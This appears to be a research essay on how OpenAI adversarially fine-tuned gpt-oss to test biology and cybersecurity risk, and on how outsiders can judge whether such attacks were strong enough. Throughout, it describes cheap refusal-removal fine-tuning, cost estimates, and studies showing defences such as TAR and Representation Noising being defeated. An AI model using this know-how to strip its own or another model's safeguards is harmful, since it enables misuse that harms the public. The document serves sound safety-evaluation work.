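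### Training the cybersecurity model

OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns help for novices, but in cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues expected most catastrophic harm to come from advanced groups that use AI to automate their operations and attack on a much larger scale. To make this possible, a model would have to carry out long sequences of steps by itself, not just help with pieces of code.

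OpenAI trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges from public competitions. The challenges covered areas such as cryptography, web applications and analyzing compiled programs. They ranged from high school to university level, though some had no assigned level. The model worked in a Linux environment with standard security tools, where it could type commands, read the results and try again. OpenAI kept a set of professional-level challenges out of the training to use in the final test.

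The model also had a web browser, and competitors often publish solutions to old challenges, so the training could have taught it to look up answers. Its scores would then have been a poor measure of its skill. To prevent this, OpenAI had o3 search for every website that hosted solutions or source code for the challenges, and then blocked those sites. It also blocked pages that contained the hidden text the model was supposed to find, and most pages that mentioned a challenge by name. Wallace and colleagues saw no cases of the model cheating through the browser.

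On the professional challenges, the fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in twelve attempts. On this measure, the fine-tuned model scored 3 percentage points lower than o3.

The harder test used five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker must find and combine weaknesses to reach a goal. In one, the model had to break into an online shop and move between several of its computers. OpenAI rated four of the ranges easy and one medium, and considered all of them simpler than a real company's network. Every model it tested, including o3, scored 0% without hints. Wallace and colleagues imply that models sometimes succeeded with hints, but OpenAI states in the model card that no model solved any scenario even with hints.

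No human experts took the cybersecurity tests, but Wallace and colleagues expected that a professional could solve all five ranges and most of the challenges. They treat a low score as strong evidence that a model lacks skills it would need to attack on its own, but they do not treat a high score as proof that it has reached High. This reasoning depends on the low score being the best the model can do.

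### Other ways of raising the cybersecurity score

Since reinforcement learning had achieved so little, OpenAI tried several other methods. It fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful solutions written by an early version of o3, and then on the same solutions reworded by gpt-oss in its own style. It also had the model propose several next commands at each step and pick the one it rated best, and looked at the effect of giving the model more attempts. No method improved the score by more than four percentage points or brought gpt-oss level with o3.

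To estimate how far repeated attempts could go, Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the professional challenge results:

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*))

Here pass@k is the percentage of challenges that the model solves at least once in *k* attempts, *p* is the success rate on a single attempt, and *α* reflects how similar the attempts are. If *α* is 1, the attempts are independent. If *α* is smaller, a model that has failed once will probably fail again for the same reason.

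As an invented example, suppose that a model succeeds on 20% of single attempts. If the attempts were independent, seven would raise its chance of at least one success above 75%. With an *α* of about 0.31, the model would need around 367 attempts to reach the same level.

Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. They call the method naive, and an estimate that extends a curve this far could easily be wrong by a large factor. They also point out that the number's practical meaning depends on the attack. A well-funded group searching publicly available code for weaknesses can fail hundreds of times on its own computers without anyone noticing. The same number of failures against a live network would probably alert its defenders. For the group searching code, 367 attempts is mainly a computing cost, which would fall as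 computing became cheaper.

### Why training helped in biology but not in cybersecurity

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology improvement to anti-refusal training and the browser, and the scores at each stage support this. Neither helped much in the cybersecurity tests. The original gpt-oss never refused a task there, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training, the model didn't try to use the browser in 74% of cases, and it found helpful information with it in only 4%.

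The model also failed mostly because of general weaknesses in carrying out long tasks, rather than a lack of security knowledge. It wasted time on commands that ran too long, made mistakes with its tools, overlooked hints, abandoned approaches that were working, and sometimes gave up and guessed. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on long tasks before the test, so Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that training on a few hundred security challenges made so little difference.

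This explanation is plausible, but a better setup might still have helped. A program that tracks time, stores notes and divides the work among several copies of the model could compensate for some of these weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues cite earlier studies in which similar setups improved performance, and they list their own simpler tools as a limitation. The cybersecurity result is good evidence that further training of this kind did not help, but weaker evidence that a patient attacker who built better tools around gpt-oss would also have failed.

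The result could change with newer models. If a lack of general skill at long tasks limited gpt-oss, the same security training might help a model with more of that skill. The zeros on the cyber ranges come from mid-2025 models, and open-weight models have become more capable since then.

### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI's adversarial fine-tuning covered two of the three risk categories in its Preparedness Framework. The third is self-improvement, a model's ability to speed up AI research. Wallace and colleagues judged that gpt-oss was not close to High in this category and that more fine-tuning was unlikely to change that. OpenAI still tested the released and anti-refusal versions on programming and research tasks. These versions scored below OpenAI's hosted models, in one case by only two percentage points, but Wallace and colleagues considered all existing frontier models to be solidly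 below High in this category.

OpenAI gave little attention to chemical weapons. Its framework treats biological and chemical risk as a single category, and the training data included some chemistry, but all of the main tests were about biology. The finding that gpt-oss stayed below High in "Biological and Chemical Risk" therefore has much less evidence for chemical risk than for biological risk.

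OpenAI also did no further pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of text. It had filtered hazardous material out of the original pre-training text, especially material on biological weapons, and had roughly halved the data from several general biology sources. An attacker could try to restore this knowledge through further pre-training. Wallace and colleagues accept that doing so might have raised the scores further, since many harmful abilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning.

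OpenAI did make one related comparison, with its o4-mini model, which is about as capable as gpt-oss overall but whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way. After OpenAI gave o4-mini the same anti-refusal training, the two models performed about equally well on biology. OpenAI concluded that the reduction had no substantial effect and suggested that an attacker might not gain much quickly by adding biology data back. The comparison is only partly relevant to the hazardous material. A model trained on half as much general biology can still learn most of it, because textbooks and papers repeat the same facts. A rare document about a dangerous method may have no substitute, so removing it could make more of a difference.

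The attack itself also had limitations. The training sets were fairly small. The security challenges covered cryptography well but included no zero-days, which are flaws in real software that its makers don't yet know about. OpenAI gave the models only a basic browser and command line, without specialist software libraries or help from other AI models. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that these limitations could have led them to underestimate what an attacker could achieve.

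OpenAI tested rival models less thoroughly than gpt-oss, which probably made gpt-oss look like a bigger step beyond existing open models than it was. It did not fine-tune DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 Thinking, saying that it lacked the capacity to repeat the training for every model, and it didn't give them a browser on its own biology tests. Their worst-case scores are therefore too low. Since OpenAI wanted to show that the step was small, this shortcut worked against its own case. That makes it more forgivable than the weaknesses in the attack on gpt-oss, which made the model look safer.

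Many of the differences between models are also small compared with the tests' margins of error, some of which were several percentage points wide, especially in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues looked only at test scores, and they note that models may also differ in how easy they are to fine-tune or how often they make things up.

### How OpenAI used the results

According to OpenAI, its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the testing and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High threshold in either category, even after "robust fine-tuning that leveraged OpenAI's field-leading training stack". Wallace and colleagues, who had not tried to settle this themselves, described their scores as one input to a decision that also takes into account how an attack might happen and which safeguards are available.

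In biology, the conclusion depended heavily on the protocol tests. The fine-tuned model scored far above the expert baseline on Gryphon Free Response and beat most individual experts on Tacit Knowledge. Its main shortfall was in debugging protocols. A reviewer had recommended removing ProtocolQA from the assessment because it represents real laboratory work imperfectly, but OpenAI kept it as a required part, replying that dropping it would leave a major gap. OpenAI also pointed out that gpt-oss can't process images, which limits its usefulness in a laboratory.

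In July 2025, less than three weeks before launching gpt-oss, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent and treated it as reaching the High threshold in biology. Unlike gpt-oss, ChatGPT Agent ran on OpenAI's own servers, with safeguards around it.

OpenAI also assessed marginal risk by asking whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. At first, it mainly compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally better. While this work was under way, Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2. OpenAI ran its own tests on both and judged them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss, so it concluded that its release would not significantly advance the state of the art. A few weeks earlier, before these two releases, the same scores would have made gpt-oss look like a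 larger advance.

Wallace and colleagues wrote that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available, and that the results were noisy. They also advised developers to consider absolute risk, since small advances can add up over many releases.

In the August 2025 abstract, Wallace and colleagues wrote that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". In the version that later appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference, they wrote that the results led them to believe the "net new harm" from the release was limited.

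The findings apply to one model and to the rivals available in August 2025, and Wallace and colleagues expected them to become outdated quickly. They wrote that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach High, and developers would then need new ways to release them safely, such as methods that stop users from fine-tuning a model for certain tasks.

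## How much money, skill and data should the simulated attacker have?

OpenAI assumed an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing. Another developer could assume one with $50 and an afternoon, fine-tune its model within those limits, and truthfully announce that it had adversarially fine-tuned the model before release. Readers would learn almost nothing from that announcement about what a capable group could do.

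Casper and colleagues point out that an attacker can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so the best defences only increase the resources this takes. An attacker with unlimited money and data could also turn a weak model into a strong one by, in effect, training a new model. An evaluation can therefore only show what an attacker could do with a given budget, and its result can't be interpreted unless the developer states that budget.

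METR treated this question as urgent when it reviewed OpenAI's method, and recommended that OpenAI clarify what it assumed about the computing power, machine learning expertise and data available to attackers with few resources. OpenAI then described its simulated attacker in the paper, which METR counted as implementing the recommendation. But that attacker is rich and skilled, so readers learn little from the description about what a poorer one could do.

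### What the budget consists of

Computing power is the easiest part to state. A developer can report how many hours it used on which chips, and a rater can multiply those hours by the rental price to get the cost. *Risk Under Pressure*, a 2026 paper on attacks that use prompts, counts arithmetic operations instead, which puts very different attacks on one scale. It doesn't cover fine-tuning, but the same unit would let a rater compare fine-tuning tests that ran on different hardware. The total should include failed runs, because an attacker would pay for those too.

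The data an attacker needs depends on their aim. An attacker who only wants to remove refusals may not need any dangerous material. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) tested its approach on several models, including gpt-oss-20b, using training examples that its title describes as benign.

Teaching a dangerous skill takes much better data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) note in *Deep Ignorance* that WMDP, a collection of documents and test questions that serves as a fairly harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge, cost more than $200,000 to make. They infer that producing good fine-tuning data could take an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time, and that genuinely hazardous data may be much harder to produce. But attackers can also use data that others have paid for. OpenAI's biology training included WMDP's biology and chemistry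 questions, which are public.

An attacker's expertise includes both machine learning and the dangerous subject. It takes machine learning skill to notice when training has damaged the model, and subject knowledge to judge whether a laboratory protocol is correct. An attacker can buy some of this expertise, but a terrorist group can't openly advertise for virologists. If a developer ran its biology test without a biologist, it simulated an attacker who didn't have one.

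Under the EU Code of Practice, 20 business days is enough for most evaluations, but an attacker can keep working on a downloaded model for years.

An attacker's tools can matter as much as fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues built models that lacked certain biology knowledge, then gave them 1,000 questions along with passages containing the answers. The models did well, even though they couldn't have answered from memory. A further defence, which scrambles the model's internal activity when the topic comes up, prevented this, but none of the defences held when the researchers combined fine-tuning with the passages. An evaluator who assumed the attacker had no search tool would have missed this weakness.

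### The price of removing refusals

*Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) gives the cost of weakening refusals in two large open-weight models. For gpt-oss-120b, the researchers spent about $5 on generating training data and $4 on training. For Google's Gemma 4 31B, they spent about $16 on data and $9 on training. gpt-oss-120b cost less to alter despite having far more weights, perhaps partly because it uses only a small share of them at a time.

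These sums paid for weaker refusals. OpenAI went further, cutting refusals to nearly 0% while checking that the model stayed capable, and work that careful would cost more. But nearly anyone able to fine-tune a model can afford the basic attack, so an evaluator has no good reason to simulate a fine-tuning attacker who leaves the refusals in place. A developer that reports only anti-refusal training has simulated an attacker with a budget of about $10.

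### A worked example

Capability training uses more data, but the computing can still be cheap. The following estimate is the writer's own and assumes supervised fine-tuning of gpt-oss-120b on 300 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. O'Brien and colleagues used about that many in their longest attacks.

A common rule of thumb for training is:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

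Parameters are the model's weights. Processing a token takes about two operations for each weight in use, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. For any one token, gpt-oss-120b uses only 5.13 billion of its 116.83 billion weights, according to OpenAI, and these are its active parameters. That gives:

6 × 5.13 billion × 300 million ≈ 9.2 × 10^18 operations

An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations per second at best. If fine-tuning runs at 20% of that speed, the job takes about 12.8 hours of chip time. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the rental price of an H100 at $2.95 an hour on 28 November, so the job would cost about $38.

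The conclusion would hold even if these assumptions were fairly inaccurate. If the chip ran at 5% of its top speed, the cost would rise to about $150. Rental prices also vary. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave a median advertised price of $3.53 an hour, which would make the original estimate $45. Adjusting all the weights also takes more memory than one chip has, so the attacker would have to rent several chips for a shorter time.

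With $1 million, the attacker could rent about 339,000 H100-hours, enough for some 26,000 runs of this size. OpenAI used 2.1 million H100-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, which would cost about $6.2 million at the same price. An attacker with a high seven-figure budget could therefore pay for as much computing as the original training run used, but not for the data, staff and failed experiments behind it.

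Data would be the main expense in a run like this one. WMDP cost over 5,000 times as much to make as the $38 of computing. A developer that specifies only its simulated attacker's computing budget leaves out what may be the main obstacle.

### Why reinforcement learning costs more

The $38 estimate assumes the attacker already has the text to train on. In reinforcement learning, which OpenAI used for most of its attack, the model has to produce that text itself by attempting each task repeatedly, and each attempt can be long. OpenAI reports that the smaller gpt-oss-20b averaged more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per problem on a set of competition mathematics problems.

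If an attacker has 1,000 tasks and the model makes 16 attempts at each, using 20,000 tokens per attempt, one pass through the tasks generates 320 million tokens. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* reports generating about 7,060 tokens per second on one B200, a newer Nvidia chip. At that speed, the pass would take about 12.6 hours. EconoTimes put the B200's rental price at $9.52 an hour, so generating the text would cost about $120, three times the estimate for the whole supervised run. The attacker would then have to grade the attempts, update the weights, and repeat the process many times.

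*Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* reports a similar pattern of costs on a small scale. In one set of training runs, the training chips cost about $35 per run, generating responses from the model under attack cost about $31 more, and having another model grade those responses cost $11 to $18.

Reinforcement learning also needs tasks that a computer can score, such as practice networks to break into, and engineers to keep everything running. Generating text for a hundred passes in the example above would cost about $12,000, far below $1 million. Much of a seven-figure budget would probably go toward trying different methods, repeating failed runs and training at a larger scale.

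### How the length of the attack changes the answer

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether an attacker could teach a model knowledge that its developer had kept out of the training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, leaving documents on dual-use biology out of the training data for some. Then they fine-tuned the models on 24,453 scientific documents on that subject, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens.

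The models trained on filtered data resisted throughout the attack, lasting more than ten times longer than models whose protections were added after training. An evaluator who stopped after twenty steps might have found both approaches durable and missed the large difference that was clear by 1,000 steps.

This experiment doesn't show what would have happened after 100,000 steps, and O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 is not very many in absolute terms. Anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run more, and a few thousand extra steps cost little. O'Brien and colleagues also used small models that had not been trained to follow instructions, and they measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions, so the exact numbers may not carry over to a model like gpt-oss.

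How well defences preserve refusals depends on attack length in the same way. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) applied six such defences to four open-weight models, then trained each model three times through a set of 9,000 harmful examples. They did 72 of these runs with different settings, and every model ended up more harmful than it started. On Llama 3.1 at the fastest training setting, the defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

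One defence kept harmfulness below 0.07 throughout on the Zephyr model. However, before the attack began, the defended Zephyr averaged 42.5% on general tests, compared with 66.4% for the ordinary version. In some other runs, the attack restored harmful behaviour but damaged the model's general ability, which would make it less useful to an attacker.

Zloczower and colleagues stress that the developer has to commit first, while the attacker decides how long to train after seeing the released weights. They recommend measuring harmfulness and general ability repeatedly as an attack continues, rather than at one stopping point. For a dangerous-capability test, this would mean reporting scores at several budgets, so that readers can see how much capability an attacker would gain by spending another $1,000 or $100,000.

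### Four kinds of attacker

Tse and colleagues' framework describes four types of people who might misuse an open-weight model. It doesn't specify how much money or how many hours of computing each type has, so two developers could interpret the same type very differently. The last column of the table gives one interpretation of what an evaluator would have to do to simulate each type.

| Attacker | Resources and methods | Matching test |
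|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Existing software, published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools; no changes to the weights | Try those tools on the released model |
| Skilled developers | One server and public tools for fine-tuning or editing a model | Remove refusals, then train on public data |
| Professional teams | Full fine-tuning, software that lets the model act as an agent, and tuning of the whole system | Train for the dangerous skill, with good tools and repeated experiments |
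| Well-resourced actors | Expertise, private data, and money and computing comparable to a developer's | Use the developer's own best methods and specialist data |

OpenAI's simulated attacker falls between the last two types. It had OpenAI's training methods and some of its private data, but Wallace and colleagues assumed it couldn't build a gpt-oss-level model from scratch, which a group with a developer's resources presumably could.

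These types are less separate than they appear in the table, because ordinary users can download a model whose safeguards a professional team or well-resourced actor has already removed. Likewise, if one group spends $500,000 making a model better at planning network attacks and then posts the weights, everyone else gets that improvement for free. An evaluator who wants to know what ordinary users could do with a model has to consider what stronger groups might release.

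Tse and colleagues expect the risk from the largest open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because those models take a lot of computing power and skill to run and fine-tune. Size offers less protection with gpt-oss, since the 120b version runs on a single high-end chip and the 20b version can run on a machine with 16 GB of memory. Even a very large modified model could reach ordinary users if somebody ran it on a server and sold access.

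### Strong or realistic?

A low score after a strong simulated attack is much more informative than one after a weak attack, which doesn't rule out much. If a team with the developer's best methods and specialist data can't get a model past a capability threshold, a small group using similar methods probably can't either. The developer can't withdraw the weights if it guesses wrong, which is a good reason to overestimate the attacker rather than underestimate it.

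A high score is harder to interpret when the simulated attacker is strong. Suppose an evaluator spends $5 million on training and the model crosses the threshold for biology. A group with $5 million and its own biologists might be able to do the same work without the model, so the release may not help it much. A novice with a laptop couldn't repeat the training and would benefit only if someone else published the altered weights. If nobody does, the developer may have withheld a useful model because of an attack that would have helped almost no one. OpenAI's attack also relied on an in-house training system and private data, so it could overstate what even a rich outsider would achieve.

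A strong test is also expensive. Even OpenAI said it lacked the capacity to repeat its own test on rival models, and most developers have fewer resources. If a rating required a simulated attack costing $1 million or more for every release, smaller developers might ignore the criterion.

The realistic attacker differs by field. In biology, OpenAI's High threshold is about novices, who couldn't do the training that OpenAI did. In cybersecurity, the main worry is advanced groups, which might have the money and skill. A strong simulated attacker is therefore realistic in cybersecurity, and much of the disagreement is about biology.

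For a model that might be dangerous, it makes sense to run the strong attack first. If the score stays well below the threshold, the developer has little need to simulate weaker attackers. If the model crosses the threshold, the developer can repeat the test with smaller budgets to find out how cheaply an attacker could reach it. OpenAI's biology scores already provide some of this information, since they are reported separately for the cheap anti-refusal training and the more expensive steps.

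### The company that retrains a model and publishes it

OpenAI simulated a strong attacker, but its threat model (its description of who might cause harm and how) left out an important case. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains gpt-oss and then releases the new weights for others to build on. OpenAI did not ask METR to consider whether such an actor could make the model more dangerous, on purpose or by accident.

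The start-up might have years of private laboratory records that neither OpenAI nor a criminal group could easily obtain. It might only want a better research assistant, but someone with worse intentions could download its model and remove any remaining refusals for a few dollars.

OpenAI could fairly reply that the start-up would be responsible for testing its own release and could have retrained another company's open-weight model instead. OpenAI would also struggle to simulate data it has never seen. These are reasonable grounds for not running the experiment, but the risk remains, and a small company may never test its version for dangerous capabilities. A developer should at least state whether its threat model includes heavy retraining by legitimate companies, so that nobody mistakes a seven-figure attack for the worst case.

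### Allowing for cheaper attacks later

An attacker budget that is realistic on release day may be too small two years later. One way to allow for this is to estimate how quickly attacks become cheaper and increase the test budget to match:

test budget = future attacker's budget × 2^(*T*/*h*)

Here *T* is the number of years the test should cover, and *h* is the number of years the cost of an attack takes to halve. For example, suppose the cost halves every year and the developer is worried about a group that will have $100,000 in three years. That group could then run an attack that costs $800,000 today, so the developer should test with that amount.

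Nobody has a reliable value for *h*, and computing doesn't always get cheaper. The rental price of an H100 rose 2.1% in the last full week of November 2026, and that of the newer H200 rose 14.7%, according to EconoTimes. The skill and data an attacker needs could fall much more suddenly. The next attacker won't have to make a data set if someone publishes a good one, and will need less skill if an easy training program is available.

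The right value of *T* is also debatable. An attacker in 2029 will probably prefer the best open-weight model of 2029 to gpt-oss, which suggests that *T* should cover only the years when a model is competitive. But an old model doesn't become less dangerous when a better one appears, and it may still be the best that runs on cheap hardware. A developer concerned about absolute risk would choose a longer period.

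Even a test with a larger budget can't include training methods that haven't been invented yet. Tse and colleagues say that estimates of the remaining risk are more uncertain for open-weight models than for models that a company runs on its own servers, and that developers should report this uncertainty. A developer whose model ends up just below a threshold after a strong attack should not assume that it will stay there.

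## How can an outsider tell whether the attack was strong enough?

A low score after adversarial fine-tuning may only mean that the evaluators' attack was weak. Evaluators call it under-elicitation when a model could have done more than the test showed.

A low score is better evidence that a model is safe when the attack is strong. Suppose half of all new models are dangerous, and harmless models always score low. A weak attack exposes 30% of the dangerous models, and a strong attack exposes 90%. A model that scores low after the weak attack still has a 41% chance of being dangerous, compared with 9% after the strong attack.

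A developer that wants to release its model has little reason to strengthen the attack. Another month of training costs money and can only leave the release decision unchanged or make it harder. Even a team acting in good faith will usually look for mistakes after an alarming result but may simply stop after a reassuring one. Under the EU Code, evaluators should match the elicitation abilities of likely misusers, but a rater needs to check that they did. Outsiders usually can't repeat the attack before release, so they have to look for signs of effort in the developer's account of it.

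### Repeated runs and varied settings

A fine-tuning attack that usually works can fail because of an unlucky random seed or a poor choice of settings. The seed is a number that determines how the training program shuffles the examples, and their order affects the result. The evaluator chooses the settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights.

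Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* by rerunning other researchers' attacks on two defences against hostile fine-tuning. One defence, from *Representation Noising* (2024), trains a model to turn its internal representations of harmful questions into noise. *Representation Noising* reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful test questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues kept the same model, code, data and settings, but shuffled the examples, which the original test had not done, and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run left the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one.

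The other defence, TAR, comes from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) and suppresses a model's knowledge of biological weapons. TAR's designers had reported that two attacks failed completely on the multiple-choice biology questions in WMDP, where guessing scores 25%, and that a third raised the score to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each of these attacks five times as well. The best run of every attack scored above 60%, close to the model's score before TAR.

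The original figures were accurate, and Qi and colleagues got similar results in some of their own runs. But readers who saw a single run could not tell how much the results varied. *Representation Noising* reported in an appendix that the defence survived three passes through the training data with one seed, but failed after one pass with another seed at the same learning rate. The team had also found a stronger attack that defeated the defence, but left it out of the main text.

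Averages can hide the same weakness. The main results for TAR averaged its performance against 28 attacks, and in the biology tests, 20 of these were the same approach with different settings. A real attacker would keep the version that worked best, so a rater should look for the highest score any attack achieved.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) automated the search for good attack settings. They tested 21 open-weight models, each with up to 8 billion weights, against nine attacks, and tried 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of model and attack, about 7,500 attempts in total. They scored the altered models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how willing, specific and convincing the answers were. Every model, including five with added defences, scored above 0.74 while keeping most of its general ability.

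They also showed that a weak attack can make a model look safer than it is. In one experiment, they limited the attacker to 64 training steps and made only 2% of the training data harmful. A defence called Booster, tuned against this attack, cut the harmfulness of one model from 0.56 to 0.07. They tuned two defences this way, and no version of either kept harmfulness below 0.82 against the full-strength attack.

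These experiments measured whether safeguards survive, rather than how dangerous a model can become, but capability tests that use fine-tuning are open to the same errors. However, few developers could afford to repeat a million-dollar training run 40 times. Casper and colleagues point out that exhaustive testing costs too much and researchers don't yet know which attack settings are necessary and which are redundant. A reasonable compromise would be to try many settings in short runs, then repeat the best one several times at full length. The developer should choose the best setting using different questions from those in the final test, since the highest of 40 noisy scores is partly luck.

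### Different kinds of attack

Better settings won't help much if the type of attack suits the model badly. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared 11 attacks on 65 models in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. Each model was a version of Meta's Llama 3 8B in which researchers had used one of eight methods to try to suppress knowledge of hazardous biology. Five of the attacks used only prompts. The other six altered the model's weights or internal activity, and two of these were hostile fine-tuning.

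On 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack, and none of the fine-tuning took more than 16 steps. Fine-tuning also matched or beat a further prompt attack on 60 models. That attack belonged to the UK AI Security Institute, and most of the researchers had no access to it. One model scored 26% on the WMDP biology questions before any attack, 28% after the best prompt attack and 66% after the best tampering attack. An evaluator who had tried only prompts on this model would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

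Che and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning gives a more cautious estimate of a model's worst behaviour than prompting does, even for models that a company hosts itself. Their evidence is strongest for models with suppressed knowledge to recover. On the ordinary Llama 3, which had nothing suppressed, the best prompt attack raised the score from 70% to 75%, while the best tampering attack reached only 71%. These brief attacks were good at exposing hidden knowledge but added little. All of the models came from a single 8-billion-weight original, so larger ones may behave differently.

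No attack works best on every model. The most damaging one in TamperBench, which combined fine-tuning with a jailbreak-style trick, came first on only 14 of the 21 models. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) showed that defences against hostile fine-tuning can be bypassed without any fine-tuning. Simple, well-known attacks raised the success rate from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. TamperBench and the 65-model study share an author, Stephen Casper, but two separate teams, Qi and colleagues and Kuo and colleagues, also found that testing with a narrow set of attacks makes a model look safer than it is.

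The 65-model study also suggests a way to test the attack. Che and colleagues knew that the original model scored 70%, so they could see how much of the hidden knowledge each attack recovered. A developer could do the same by running its attack on a model with a known, suppressed skill. If the attack failed to recover that skill, a low score on the new model would mean very little. If it succeeded, the rater could rule out a badly broken attack, but the attack might still be poor at teaching new skills.

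### Learning curves

A learning curve plots a model's score against the amount of training. If the score is still rising when training ends, the developer stopped too early, and an attacker could continue. If it has been flat for a long time, more of the same training probably wouldn't help.

A flat curve can also come from a faulty attack. Qi and colleagues investigated why some attacks on TAR had failed and found that training became unstable in the first few steps. They suspect that very large early changes to the weights damaged the model. Making the early changes smaller largely solved the problem, and the attack then worked consistently. An evaluator who saw only the failed run could have mistaken this instability for a lack of knowledge in the model.

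A rater should therefore ask for two curves, one for the tasks the model trained on and one for the danger tests. If the model clearly got better at its training tasks while its danger score stayed flat, the training worked but did not make the model more dangerous. If it didn't improve at either, poor training may explain the flat danger score. Even in the first case, better data might have raised the danger score.

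### Refusals and lack of skill

An attacker can remove refusals cheaply, so a rater needs to see them separately from failures of skill. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured them with different sets of questions and then multiplied the results:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

Accuracy is the share of WMDP's multiple-choice questions for which the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option. Reading the probabilities directly gives an answer even when the model would refuse to write one. The compliance rate is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model tries to answer. The "safety gap" is the difference in effective dangerous capability between the model with its safeguards and the same model without them.

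The main example was the Llama 3 family, from 1 billion to 405 billion weights. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, but after training on 51 harmful examples or a similar attack, some complied with up to 95%.

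Suppose that the smallest and largest models both complied with 5% of requests with their safeguards on and 95% with them removed. Their effective dangerous capability would be about 0.03 and 0.04 with safeguards, and about 0.52 and 0.81 without them. Someone who tested only the guarded versions would see almost no difference between the two, although the larger one would be considerably more useful to an attacker who removed the safeguards. Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in both Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, where the safety gap grew with model size.

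The formula gives a rough estimate. A model that answers harmless biology questions well may do worse on dangerous ones, and then the product overstates the risk. The two families also had fairly ordinary safeguards, so the gap might be smaller for a model with better ones. But the formula is useful to a rater because the developer must report both numbers. If a developer reports one combined score, a reader can't tell how much an afternoon of anti-refusal training would change it.

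Refusals also vary from one attempt to the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) finds that asking a model once gave the wrong classification for 7.6% of prompts, and recommends trying each prompt at least three times. A developer that reports a refusal rate near zero should say how many times it tried each prompt.

### Damage to the model

When Hossain and colleagues chose attack settings only to make Qwen3-8B as harmful as possible, one of the attacks lowered its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from 59% to 18%. That model would agree to a dangerous request but probably give poor advice. For their main results, they therefore counted only attacks that lowered a model's MMLU-Pro score by at most 10% of its original value.

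If clumsy training during the attack lowers a model's general ability, its scores on biology or hacking tests may fall too. The model would then look safer than it is, because a more careful attacker would do better. Developers should report general test results from before and after the attack to rule this out.

Outsiders also need a test of general ability that can detect damage from the attack. Dombrowski and colleagues found that fine-tuning barely changed multiple-choice accuracy but typically made written answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse. The loss was smaller in larger models. Removing refusals by editing the weights directly, without training, had little effect on the written answers. An evaluator who tried only fine-tuning and checked only multiple-choice scores would have missed both the damage and an easy way to avoid it.

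### Tests kept out of training

If the evaluators train a model on the questions they later test it with, or on very similar ones, its score will be too high. This matters less when the score is low, because failing after training on similar questions is fairly strong evidence that the model lacks the skill. Overlap is a bigger problem when the developer wants to show how much each stage of the attack added, or to compare the model with a rival that didn't get the same training.

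Separate tests also help catch a model that does badly only on familiar ones. The first version of TAR scored about 25% on WMDP's biology questions in their standard format, no better than guessing. When Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in an ordinary chat format and read the model's full answers, it scored above 45%. The designers had taken the model's failure to pick the right letter as evidence that it lacked the knowledge. A later version of TAR didn't have this weakness. A rater should look for results in more than one question format, and from at least one test that the developer didn't use while building the model or its safeguards.

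### Attempts, computing and tools

Repeated attempts, longer reasoning and better tools can raise a model's score without changing its weights. Casper and colleagues note that a little fine-tuning combined with repeated reasoning can make a model much more capable than advertised, and that researchers don't understand this effect well for open-weight models.

A rater can judge the effect of repeated attempts from a series of scores, such as the success rate after one, ten and a hundred tries. If the score has stopped rising, the rater can rule out more tries alone as a way past the threshold. Otherwise, the developer needs to explain why an attacker couldn't keep trying.

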